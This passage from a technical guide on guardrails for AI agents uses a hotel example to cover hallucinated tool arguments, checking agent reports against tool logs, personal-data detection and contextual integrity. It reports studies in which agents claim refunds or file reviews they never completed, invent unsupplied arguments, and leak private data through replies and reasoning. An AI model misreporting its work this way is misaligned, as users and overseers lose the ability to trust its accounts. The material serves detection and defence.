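Under this definition, an invented date isn't an error if it happens to be the one the guest wanted. A hotel would still want to catch it, since the next guess may be wrong.

The test set has 693 trajectories from 7 agent frameworks, of which 443 are hallucinated. Human annotators initially agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a trajectory was hallucinated, but in only 77.9% on which step was responsible. Thirteen models then judged the trajectories, each given the question and the whole trajectory but not the correct answer. The table gives percentages, and F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated trajectories.

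| Judge | F1, hallucinated or not | Responsible step found | Responsible step found, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 41.1 | 14.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.6 | 33.4 | 19.4 |
| Average of five proprietary models | 65.7 | 35.7 | 11.6 |
| Random guessing | 48.5 | 8.7 | 7.2 |

The 11.6% for tool-use errors is an average across five models, although the paper's introduction presents it as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. GPT-5 did worse than guessing on these errors. Liu and colleagues suggest the errors are hard to find because the judge must track the environment's state after each call.

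As with FaithBench, selecting difficult cases lowered these scores. Liu and colleagues had four models judge every trajectory and removed those on which all four agreed about both the label and the step. The four included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the selection probably lowered their scores more than Claude's.

GPT-5 found the responsible step in 32.7% of trajectories when given the whole trajectory in one prompt. Showing it one step at a time raised this to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. A guardrail that checks every call before it runs has to work one step at a time anyway, and doing so also avoids some of the difficulty of long trajectories. With the whole trajectory in one prompt, GPT-5's success rate was 40.3% on trajectories with up to five steps, but only 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

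Newer models still miss many errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* also tested its models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real agent trajectories into which other models had inserted errors. The best accuracy at deciding whether a trajectory contained an error was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TRAIL, a set of traces in which people marked naturally occurring errors. Reading each trace in one pass, the model located 55% of the errors in general-assistant tasks and 21% in software tasks. The three tests differ too much to show a trend.

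### Arguments the user never supplied

Checking one argument before a tool call runs is a narrower task than finding an error in a finished trajectory. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a detector for ungrounded arguments, meaning values that the user never gave, explicitly or implicitly. A guessed value counts as ungrounded even if it turns out to be correct.

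A language model played a user who knows the full goal and reveals it gradually, so that getting training labels took little human work. In one example, the goal is a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027. A list hidden from the agent records which details the user has supplied (1) and which are still missing (0).

| Argument | After the user names Sydney | After the user adds Melbourne |
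|---|---|---|
| Departure city | 0 | 1 |
| Destination | 1 | 1 |
| Date | 0 | 0 |

If the agent now books a flight for any date, software compares the call with the list and labels it "ungrounded: date". These automatic labels matched a human's in 89% of cases. A person corrected the labels in the test sets, but the training labels still contain errors.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of extra parameters attached to the agent's own model. While the model writes a tool call, the detector processes the same text and computes its own version of the model's activations. Software then adds a marker after the call, and the detector outputs "ok", "wrong tool", or "ungrounded" with the name of the argument.

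The detector uses activations because the model's output probabilities don't reliably distinguish invented values from supplied ones. The model often gives an invented value a probability above 80%, and it sometimes gives a lower probability to values the user did supply. The difference is clearer in the activations. The detector's average probability for "ungrounded" rose from 16% when the model had written only the tool's name to 95% as soon as it had written the name of the unsupported argument. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh took the activations at the marker from an ungrounded call and inserted them while the detector was processing a sound one. The detector's verdict changed to "ungrounded" in 96% of cases, although the text of the call was still sound.

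They compared the detector with a separate model fine-tuned on the same training data but given only the text. The table gives ROC AUC for detecting ungrounded arguments, first on tasks like those in training and then on a different collection of tools.

| Agent's model | Test tasks | Latent Critic | Separate text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Similar to training | 0.966 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-4B | Different collection | 0.925 | 0.884 |
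| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | Similar to training | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | Different collection | 0.649 | 0.630 |

Semantic entropy, like SelfCheckGPT, looks for differences between several outputs. It reached only 0.639 on the tasks in the first row because the model often invents the same value in every output.

On the same tasks, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the Latent Critic caught only 38.7% of the ungrounded calls, and the text detector caught 28.3%. The results for the Llama model show that such a detector can transfer very badly to new tools.

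Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the detector block calls by the Qwen agent. They tested two versions with the same detector, one that sent the agent a general error message and one that named the invented argument in the message. The table gives percentages for tasks similar to those in training.

| | No check | General message | Message naming the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed arguments that were correct | 49.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
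| Required arguments that the agent executed correctly | 54.8 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| Tasks completed | 16.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| Sound calls blocked | – | 9.4 | 2.9 |

With the general message, the agent often guessed again or changed the wrong argument. Naming the argument made the agent more likely to ask the user a question or correct the call, and it recovered from 37.0% of blocks instead of 23.9%. On the different collection of tools, it completed about 2% of tasks with or without the check. Instead of relying on the agent here, a hotel could have ordinary code ask the guest for the missing date.

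The detector may miss that the agent invented a date if the user says only "2 PM" and the tool needs a date and time. It can also wrongly flag an email subject line that the user was happy to let the agent write. It needs access to the model's weights, but adds less than 10 milliseconds per call.

With a closed model, the hotel could use software to record whether each required argument came from the guest, an earlier tool result or an approved default, and to hold the call if any argument came from none of them. Exact matching is enough for a booking number, but interpreting "the Friday after next" requires a model or a date parser. This check would not catch a call that sends correctly sourced private data to the wrong recipient.

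### Comparing a report with the tool log

Sometimes an agent makes the right tool calls but misreports what they achieved. A guardrail can catch this by comparing the action, object, status and amount in the agent's report with the tool log. For example, if a guest cancelled booking 4127, which cost €200, and the agent says the hotel has paid a full refund, the guardrail would check that the log shows a completed refund of €200 for that booking.

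| Detail | The agent's claim | Tool log | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | Refund call, accepted | Yes |
| Object | This guest's booking | Booking 4127 | Yes |
| Status | Paid | Pending | No |
| Amount | Full, so €200 | €100 | No |

A check that only looked for a successful refund call would pass the claim, even though the call's success means only that the payment system accepted the request. The guardrail should hold the reply and have the agent write that the hotel has requested a refund of €100 and the payment is pending.

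A language model or a fixed template has to turn the agent's wording into these four details, and ordinary code can do the comparison. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) avoids interpreting free text by requiring the agent to submit a structured list of claims, each pointing to a record of a tool result. Code then checks that the record exists, belongs to this task, shows success and concerns the right object and date. It also recalculates the claimed value from the record. The agent may finish only if every required claim passes. The hotel could also generate the sentence about the refund from the verified record, since an agent that submits a correct list could still write something different to the guest.

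If €100 was the wrong refund, but the agent sent that amount to the payment tool and reported it accurately, all four details would still match the log. The hotel therefore has to compare the amount with its cancellation policy before the refund call runs.

### How often agents report work they haven't done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. The agents claimed success in about 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 48% of the retail tasks they failed. Because they completed most tasks, these false claims occurred in roughly one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

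False claims accounted for only 3% of failures in telecom support. The simulated customer there could also check the system's state, which may have discouraged such claims or exposed them early. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways too.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a simpler kind of false report. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the tool results to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared in a tool result. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the unread files.

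| Model | Runs | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents increased the number of files read, but for each of the six models tested, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

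The rates come from only five scenarios and are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. That figure gives a better idea of ordinary work, at least among developers who share their logs publicly.

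### What a log-based check can catch

The file-review test shows that a log-based check can work well when the claim is simple. Code can compare the files the user listed with those in the tool results, and a model is needed only to interpret the agent's report. Many other claims about completed work require more judgement to check.

Advani gave five language models the conversations, including the tool calls and results, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. No combination of model and prompt exceeded a ROC AUC of 0.65. The models tended to rate a task as completed when the agent's closing message was confident. A small classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks. It could flag conversations for review, but when it flagged one in ten, half of the flags were false. It also lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and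 tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Such a classifier learns how agents tend to write when they make false claims, so it cannot confirm that a claimed refund exists.

The judges in that test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to check the coding reports against the session records. When given a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 59.7% of them, with 78.8% precision. Their own checker, FaithDetector, uses the same model but identifies each claim separately and looks for specific kinds of error, such as evidence that belongs to a different version of the program. It caught 87.0%, with 90.9% precision. Its average F1 score across faithful and unfaithful claims was 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the plain request. The experiment doesn't show which changes helped, and the scores leave out claims that the annotators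 couldn't settle from the records.

In many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected, the agent had taken a real action but misreported it. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the log was for the previous version. Another agent ran a code-checking tool, kept only the line showing that the tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". The tool can print that line even when it finds errors. In the terms of the hotel example, the first agent got the object wrong and the second got the status wrong.

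### Where logs fall short

A log records what a tool returned, which may differ from what happened. *AgentSWE* (2026) warns that a completed log entry doesn't establish that the workspace reached the intended state. The study compared agents' claims with their action logs, the resulting state and the files they produced. In 13 of 33 runs that delivered a working agent, at least one claim contradicted this evidence.

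A checker can examine the final state as well as the trace. Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, which searches both for evidence. Each piece of evidence must point to its source, such as a stored value or a tool result. Code compares exact values, and a separate model call checks whether a passage supports a claim that needs interpretation. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one sound version, using GPT-5.6 Sol for every checker.

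| Checker | Evidence | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Trace and state | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | Full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Full trace and state | 74% | 7% |

Some of the faults were silent write failures, in which the agent's action leaves the state unchanged. Sauron caught all of these without false alarms. Archipelago, which compares snapshots of the state before and after the run, also distinguished these runs from sound ones perfectly, but it did poorly on most other faults. Autorubric and Gandalf flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. Gandalf's result shows that access to the state isn't enough if the checker fails to compare it with the trace. The same team designed both Sauron and the faults, so its 97% may not carry over to naturally occurring faults.

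For the hotel, this means reading the refund record from the payment system after the call and comparing the agent's reply with that record. A pending refund may still fail, so the reply should give its status at the time of the check.

Records can also be missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log has a valid signature. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. For another email, the agent's log lacks the identifier needed to match it to an approval, and the server's log for that hour is gone. The paper classifies both emails as undecidable.

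Signatures and hashes can help detect changes to recorded tool calls, but they can't reveal actions that were never recorded. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that uses hooks in the agent's software to record each tool's name, arguments and reported result. It stores a hash, a short code calculated from the records, so that a later check can detect a changed entry. If the harness writes a file directly to disk and the hooks don't record it, the hash won't reveal the write.

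A guardrail therefore needs a third verdict for claims that the records neither support nor contradict. If the hotel's log has no entry for a refund, the agent may have invented the refund, or the log may be incomplete. The agent shouldn't tell the guest that the refund is on its way, but it shouldn't immediately issue another one either, because the hotel might pay twice. It should look for the refund in the payment system, and pass the case to staff if there is no record there either.

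## Finding personal data and secrets in an output

To catch the other guest's phone number in the hotel agent's reply, a guardrail has to detect that a string of digits is a phone number and then determine whose it is. The format of the text is sometimes enough for the first step.

### Patterns and checksums

Card numbers, email addresses and many access keys have a regular form that a short formula, called a regular expression, can describe. This one finds 16-digit card numbers:

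`\b(?:\d[ -]?){15}\d\b`

Here `\d` stands for any digit and `[ -]?` for an optional space or hyphen. The `{15}` repeats that pair 15 times, and the final `\d` matches the sixteenth digit. Each `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the pattern skips longer unbroken strings of digits.

The pattern matches 4111 1111 1111 1111, a common test number, but it would also match a 16-digit order number. Card numbers contain a checksum that helps to separate the two:

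1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

In the test number, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. The same steps give 64 for 1234 5678 9012 3456, which fails. About one in ten random numbers passes, so the checksum removes roughly 90% of accidental matches.

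A checksum can't establish what a number is for. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives labelling rules under which the test number isn't a card number if the text calls it an order number, and 1234 5678 9012 3456 is a card number if the text calls it one, even though it fails the checksum. The second rule makes sense for a guardrail, because a customer who mistypes one digit of a real card number still reveals the other 15.

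Some API keys are easier to find than payment card numbers. GitHub's access tokens, for example, have a fixed prefix and a checksum. Passwords have no fixed form. Phone numbers have many forms and no checksum, so a pattern for them has to be loose.

### Names, addresses and Presidio

Names don't follow a pattern, so software finds them with a model that labels each word, a task called named entity recognition. In "Hi John Doe", the model should label "John" as the beginning of a name, "Doe" as its continuation and "Hi" as neither.

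Presidio, which Microsoft originally developed, combines both methods. Regular expressions find emails, phone numbers and other structured data, while a language-processing model finds people and places. Each recogniser returns the type of data, its position and a confidence score, which nearby words such as "phone" can raise. Developers can add their own recognisers, for example for booking numbers. Presidio then replaces each detected passage, by default with its type, so `Call Anna Berg on 020 7946 0123` should become `Call <PERSON> on <PHONE_NUMBER>`.

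Each part has its own weaknesses. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers in the test set, perhaps because invented card numbers usually fail the checksum. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 real tutoring sessions in which a platform had used Presidio with some custom rules, and found that this setup had missed 159 names. In the paper's recreated examples, Presidio recognised "Olivia" after a greeting but missed the name when it wasn't capitalised.

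### Detectors trained on personal data

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), is a fine-tuned detector that anyone can download. It detects eight categories of text, including private phone numbers, addresses and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it estimates the probability of 33 labels. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins, continues, ends or is the whole of a passage, and one more label marks tokens in no category. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could produce an invalid sequence, such as an ending without a beginning, so an algorithm finds the best valid sequence for the whole text.

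Privacy Filter depends heavily on context. In synthetic English examples, it found 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the clue came after, and only 32% when there was no clue. Pattern matching would catch most of the numbers without clues, so running both is worthwhile.

Its phone category is meant to exclude business numbers, which suits a hotel whose replies often include the reception's number. However, the detector infers whose number it is from the text alone, so it will probably let the other guest's mobile number through if the agent mistakenly presents it as the reception's.

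Searching for secrets produces many false alarms. On a collection of program files, Privacy Filter caught 96.5% of the tokens in real credentials, but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged weren't labelled as secrets. Hashes, placeholders and sample keys look much like real credentials.

### Tests on real text and in several languages

Most test sets for personal data are synthetic because publishing real data would itself be a leak. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues tested several detectors on 13,613 real texts written by students on an online course. Together, the texts contained names, web addresses, emails and nine phone numbers.

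| Detector | Recall | Precision | Phone numbers found, of 9 | False phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, with its stronger name model | 84% | 21% | 8 | 37 |
| Azure AI Language | 92% | 25% | 8 | 161 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 78% | 66% | 5 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 96% | 60% | 8 | 4 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, although nine phone numbers are too few to rank the detectors on that category. Presidio and Azure probably had low precision partly because the labels counted only students' names, so flagging an author whom a student had cited was an error. Ji and colleagues also trained a second model to check each detection by the fine-tuned one. The second model raised precision to 89% but lowered recall to 80%, and it rejected six of the eight phone numbers that the first had correctly found.

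Hsu and Berlin set each detector's thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that it wrongly flagged any given category in at most 0.1% of them. They then measured recall on two synthetic datasets. Their own 141-million-parameter detector found 90% of the phone numbers in one dataset, compared with 95% for Privacy Filter, and 99.5% in the other, compared with 87% for Privacy Filter.

Their labels strongly affect such results. GPT-5 Mini relabelled the data using one written definition per category, and the detector's recall on driving licence numbers was 91% under the new labels but 31% under the original ones. Many of the original labels marked codes whose type was not clear from the text. For example, one sentence told someone to bring "your YV9022888", which was labelled a passport number. The new labels are more sensible for a guardrail, but they favour a detector trained on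 the same definitions.

Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% of card, tax and social security numbers in each of six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) compared the filter with Presidio on synthetic customer-support text. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.60 in English and 0.65 in Spanish, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for Presidio. On a harder test of finding people's names in general text, Privacy Filter scored only 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. In OpenAI's own earlier tests on synthetic personal data, recall was 86% in Arabic and 89% in Russian. Those tests used different languages, texts and kinds of data, so the results don't conflict, but a hotel with many Ukrainian guests should test name detection before relying on it.

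Training on a small set of local examples can make up much of the difference. Uppala found that in French, German and Spanish, an older multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter after training on 100 labelled examples. Privacy Filter had no such training, although it can be adapted the same way.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge can find personal data that has no recognisable form, such as a remark that the guest in room 12 is in town for chemotherapy. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages, with 51 types of data. The two prompted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, had F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.60, compared with 0.51 for Privacy Filter and 0.20 for Presidio. The prompted models scored highest in every language. For the most sensitive types, which include health, religion and criminal offences, Claude's recall was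 77% and Presidio's was 7%.

Pattern matching still helps when a prompted language model checks for personal data. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined regular expressions with a language model for 13 locales where labelled data is scarce. The combination scored 17% higher on weighted F1 than prompted models alone.

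### Matching with known secrets

The hotel has a list of its guests' phone numbers, so it doesn't have to infer from context whether a number is private. Code first converts numbers to one format, so that 020 7946 0123 and +44 20 7946 0123 become the same string, and then looks for an exact match. The reception's number passes because it isn't on the list. The other guest's number matches an entry, and the record shows whose it is. Deciding whether the guest receiving the output may see that number is a separate step.

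If the guardrail keeps a copy of the guest list, that copy could also leak. The guardrail can instead store a keyed hash of each phone number and compare it with the keyed hash of any number in the reply. An ordinary hash gives phone numbers little protection because there are only 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers, so a thief could hash all of them and look for matches. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, which the hotel can store elsewhere so that a thief who has only the hashes can't run this search.

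The hotel can put a marker, such as a long random string, in confidential documents and block any output that contains it. Such a string almost never appears by chance, so false alarms are very rare. But the check misses any leak that doesn't include the marker.

Another target is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the agent. A guardrail can compare it with the reply by counting shared sequences of words. If G is the set of five-word sequences in a protected sentence and R is the set in the reply, then

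overlap = |G ∩ R| / |G|

Suppose the hotel's system prompt contains the sentence "Offer a 20% discount only to guests who threaten to cancel". That sentence has 11 words, so it contains seven five-word sequences.

| What the reply contains | Kind of disclosure | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Copy | 7/7 |
| "We make offers to guests who threaten to cancel" | Partial | 2/7 |
| "Say you'll leave and we can take a fifth off" | Paraphrase | 0/7 |
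| "Wer mit Stornierung droht, bekommt 20 % Rabatt" | Translation | 0/7 |

All four replies reveal the hotel's tactic, but a threshold of one half would stop only the first. A lower threshold would catch the second as well, but it would also block ordinary replies that repeat parts of the prompt, such as the cancellation policy. A prompted judge can compare meanings instead of words, but its prompt must specify which instructions are confidential. Passwords and keys shouldn't be in the system prompt.

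Partial disclosure is a problem for matching numbers too. Suppose the agent reveals only the last four digits of a guest's phone number, and the hotel has 5,000 guests on file. If the endings are random, the share of all four-digit strings that match at least one guest is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A check on four-digit endings would flag many years and prices. Pattern-based detection also often misses partial mentions, such as initials or the last digits of an identity number. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of partial ones, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial ones. An exact match can also miss digits written as words unless code converts them first, and Privacy Filter found only 67% of personal data in that form.

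### Memorised data

An agent can also reveal a phone number that the hotel has never held. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, explains that language models can memorise exact sequences from their training data, especially ones that occur often. Memorisation could explain Fernando's unwanted calls. A hotel that fine-tunes its agent on old guest conversations creates the same risk for those guests, so it should remove their details first.

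The methods give different results for the phone numbers that might appear in the hotel's reply.

| Whose number it is | Phone pattern | Detector of private numbers | Match with guest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another guest | Flags it | Flags it if the context looks private | Flags it and identifies the guest |
| The hotel's reception | Flags it | Should pass it | Passes it |
| The guest who is asking | Flags it | Flags it if the context looks private | Flags it unless the check knows who is asking |
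| A stranger, from training data | Flags it | Flags it if the context looks private | Passes it |

For the last row, the hotel needs a list of approved business numbers. It could then hold back any number that is neither on that list nor in the current guest's record.

### Private data in written reasoning

Private data can also leak through an agent's written reasoning. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder et al., 2026) tested how often six models repeat personal data from their prompts. The first prompt contained a synthetic detail from one of 11 types of data, such as a phone number that the user gave as their own. A second prompt asked for the detail, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step and list the steps. The study counted any repetition in the reasoning or the answer as a leak, assuming that the assistant's policy forbade it. Each model was run 100 times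 for each combination of data type and prompt style.

The models leaked the detail in 52.3% of direct runs and 86.3% of step-by-step runs. For phone numbers, the average leak rate rose from 25% to 82%. Llama 3.3 went from 17% to 99%, and Claude Opus from 3% to 92%. The models leaked card numbers least often, and Claude Opus never leaked one under either prompt.

The rates are probably far higher than in ordinary use, because the prompts asked for the data outright. The step-by-step prompt also differed in other ways, such as telling the model to recall the earlier conversation, so reasoning may not account for the whole increase. A second experiment isolates the effect of reasoning better by limiting reasoning tokens. Across five models, the leak rate was 39% with no reasoning, 57% with up to 138 tokens and 67% with up to 1,035. Most of the models levelled off straight away, but OpenAI's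 o3 rose from 0% at 138 tokens to 57% at 1,035, possibly because the shorter limits cut off its responses.

Ahrend and colleagues define recall for leaks as

recall = leaked sensitive tokens / sensitive tokens in the prompt

If the hotel's prompt contains ten sensitive tokens and the reasoning repeats six, recall is 0.6, and a lower score is better. In the results for gatekeepers, the checks meant to stop these leaks, recall has its usual meaning of the share caught, so a higher score is better.

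They also weight each type of data by risk. Names, sex, job titles and employers have a weight of 1. Phone numbers, emails, birth dates and two kinds of device address have a weight of 3, and card and social security numbers have a weight of 9. If F1ₖ is a gatekeeper's F1 on type k and wₖ is that type's weight, then

risk-weighted F1 = Σ wₖF1ₖ / Σ wₖ

The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 37, so card and social security numbers make up almost half of the score. A gatekeeper that missed every phone number but was otherwise perfect would still score 34/37, or 0.92. A hotel that worries mainly about phone numbers should look at the results for that type.

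The rule-based gatekeeper used simple patterns, such as a plus sign for phone numbers, so it could miss a number written without a country code. GLiNER2 is a general model with 205 million parameters. Without further training, it finds passages that match labels written in ordinary words, such as "phone number". The two prompted judges were o4-mini and Claude Opus. The table gives risk-weighted F1.

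| Model that wrote the text | Rules | GLiNER2 | o4-mini judge | Claude Opus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.671 | 0.982 | 0.923 | 0.998 |
| Mixtral | 0.694 | 0.962 | 0.761 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 | 0.696 | 0.882 | 0.652 | 0.964 |
| o3 | 0.674 | 0.933 | 0.876 | 0.666 |
| Claude Opus | 0.421 | 0.668 | 0.490 | 0.566 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.256 |
| Average | 0.632 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.741 |

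GLiNER2 had the best average, although it caught 56% of leaks and the Claude Opus judge caught 85%. Ahrend and colleagues attribute this to GLiNER2's better results on high-risk data. The rules caught 41% of leaks and o4-mini caught 49%. A simple word-based classifier did worst, catching 32% of leaks with a risk-weighted F1 of 0.310.

They suggest that the gatekeepers did badly on DeepSeek-R1 because its long reasoning transforms the data. That is doubtful, since they counted only complete repetitions as leaks. The scoring may explain part of the poor results. DeepSeek-R1 leaked a card number in only one of its 100 step-by-step runs, and Claude Opus in none, yet card numbers carry almost a quarter of the total weight. Missing one card number could therefore lower a gatekeeper's score on DeepSeek-R1's text by up to 0.24. The scoring can't explain all of the Claude Opus judge's failure on that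 text, because the judge's recall was also only 52%.

A judge can repeat the data it is checking. During development, Ahrend and colleagues found that judges tended to give long answers that could spread the leak. In their final prompts, they forbid quoting and ask for a short structured verdict. But the prompt for the Claude Opus judge also contains an example in which the judge copies the whole output into its response after finding no leak. If the judge misses a phone number, the number then also appears in its response and perhaps in its logs. It would be safer for the judge to return only a verdict and the type of data, and for code to mask the data.

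### What over-masking costs

Masking can remove information that the user needs. In the tutoring sessions, Zhou and colleagues found wrong redactions in 3,015 of the 4,648 masked messages, or 65%. In one message, a phone number placeholder had replaced the number on the right-hand side of an equation, so a student could not have solved it. The original text was no longer available, so they used a language model to identify wrong redactions from context, and researchers checked samples and refined its instructions.

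On a repaired version of the data, Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 passages as dates. Gemini 3 Pro, with a prompt that marked which messages were about maths, wrongly flagged 16. Gemini's precision was 89%, compared with 25% for Presidio, at about the same recall. A language model also produced the reference labels, which may favour Gemini somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

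False alarms add up across categories, as they do across claims. If a detector has a 0.1% false alarm rate for each of Hsu and Berlin's 12 categories, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1.2% of harmless conversations. In the hotel example, a false alarm might hide a booking reference or reception's phone number, and the guest would have to ask again.

Some personal data also belongs in the answer. A guest who asks which email address is on the booking needs to see it. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that models detect personal data fairly well but are much worse at deciding which details a question requires. Training may help, since *CAPID* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised an 8B model's accuracy at judging relevance from 51% to 93%.

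The choice of replacement affects how much of the meaning is kept. If every name gets the same label, a sentence like "PERSON told PERSON to call PERSON" is almost useless. The prompt in *Disclose with Care* (2026) uses one numbered placeholder per person throughout the conversation, so the reader can still follow who did what. Researchers who share datasets sometimes insert realistic false details instead, which makes any real details the detector missed harder to spot. A hotel shouldn't do this in a live reply, because the guest might call the invented number and reach a stranger.

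## Deciding whether a recipient may see the information

A reply that contains a guest's phone number may be harmless, because the guest may have asked which number is on her booking. A reply can also leak information without containing a name, number or address. If a caller asks whether Anna Berg is staying at the hotel tonight and the agent answers "Yes", the caller now knows where to find her.

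### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed contextual integrity to explain what people object to when new technology changes where their information goes. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), privacy means that personal information flows appropriately, which is different from keeping it secret. A guest who gives the hotel her number loses no privacy, because guests expect hotels to have it. The norms that decide whether a flow is appropriate have five parameters:

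- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, a condition on the flow such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty

In the hotel example, the sender is always the agent and the subject is always Anna Berg.

| Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
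| Anna Berg | Her phone number | She has proved who she is | Yes |
| Another guest | Her phone number | She gave it for contact about her booking | No |
| A taxi firm | Her phone number | She asked the hotel to book a taxi | Yes |
| A caller | Whether she is staying | She has agreed to nothing | No |
| A police officer | Whether she is staying | A court has ordered disclosure | Probably |

Changing a single parameter can reverse the decision about whether a recipient may see the information. Nissenbaum cites surveys in which people interpreted the description of a practice differently when it left out a parameter. A guardrail prompt that asks only whether a reply contains sensitive information also leaves out parameters, such as who will receive the reply.

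A recipient's role justifies access only in the setting it belongs to. Anna Berg's doctor, for example, may read her medical notes at the clinic but not as a guest at the hotel. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats people who could properly receive the information elsewhere, but not in the current conversation, as a separate case. The purpose of sharing also matters. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that use should become a sixth parameter of contextual integrity.

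### Oversharing in ordinary tasks

Agents often disclose too much even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 invented tasks. Each task has a user's instruction, the results of several tool calls and some remembered facts about the user, with private details scattered among ordinary material such as email signatures. The model then produces the final message or other action.

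The test counts how often an agent leaks sensitive information and how often it omits information that the task needs. An agent that wrote nothing would never leak, so we can learn little from the leak rate alone. The figures in the table are percentages of responses.

| Model | Leaked | Omitted | Neither | Neither, with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
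| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 | 10.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 47.9 |

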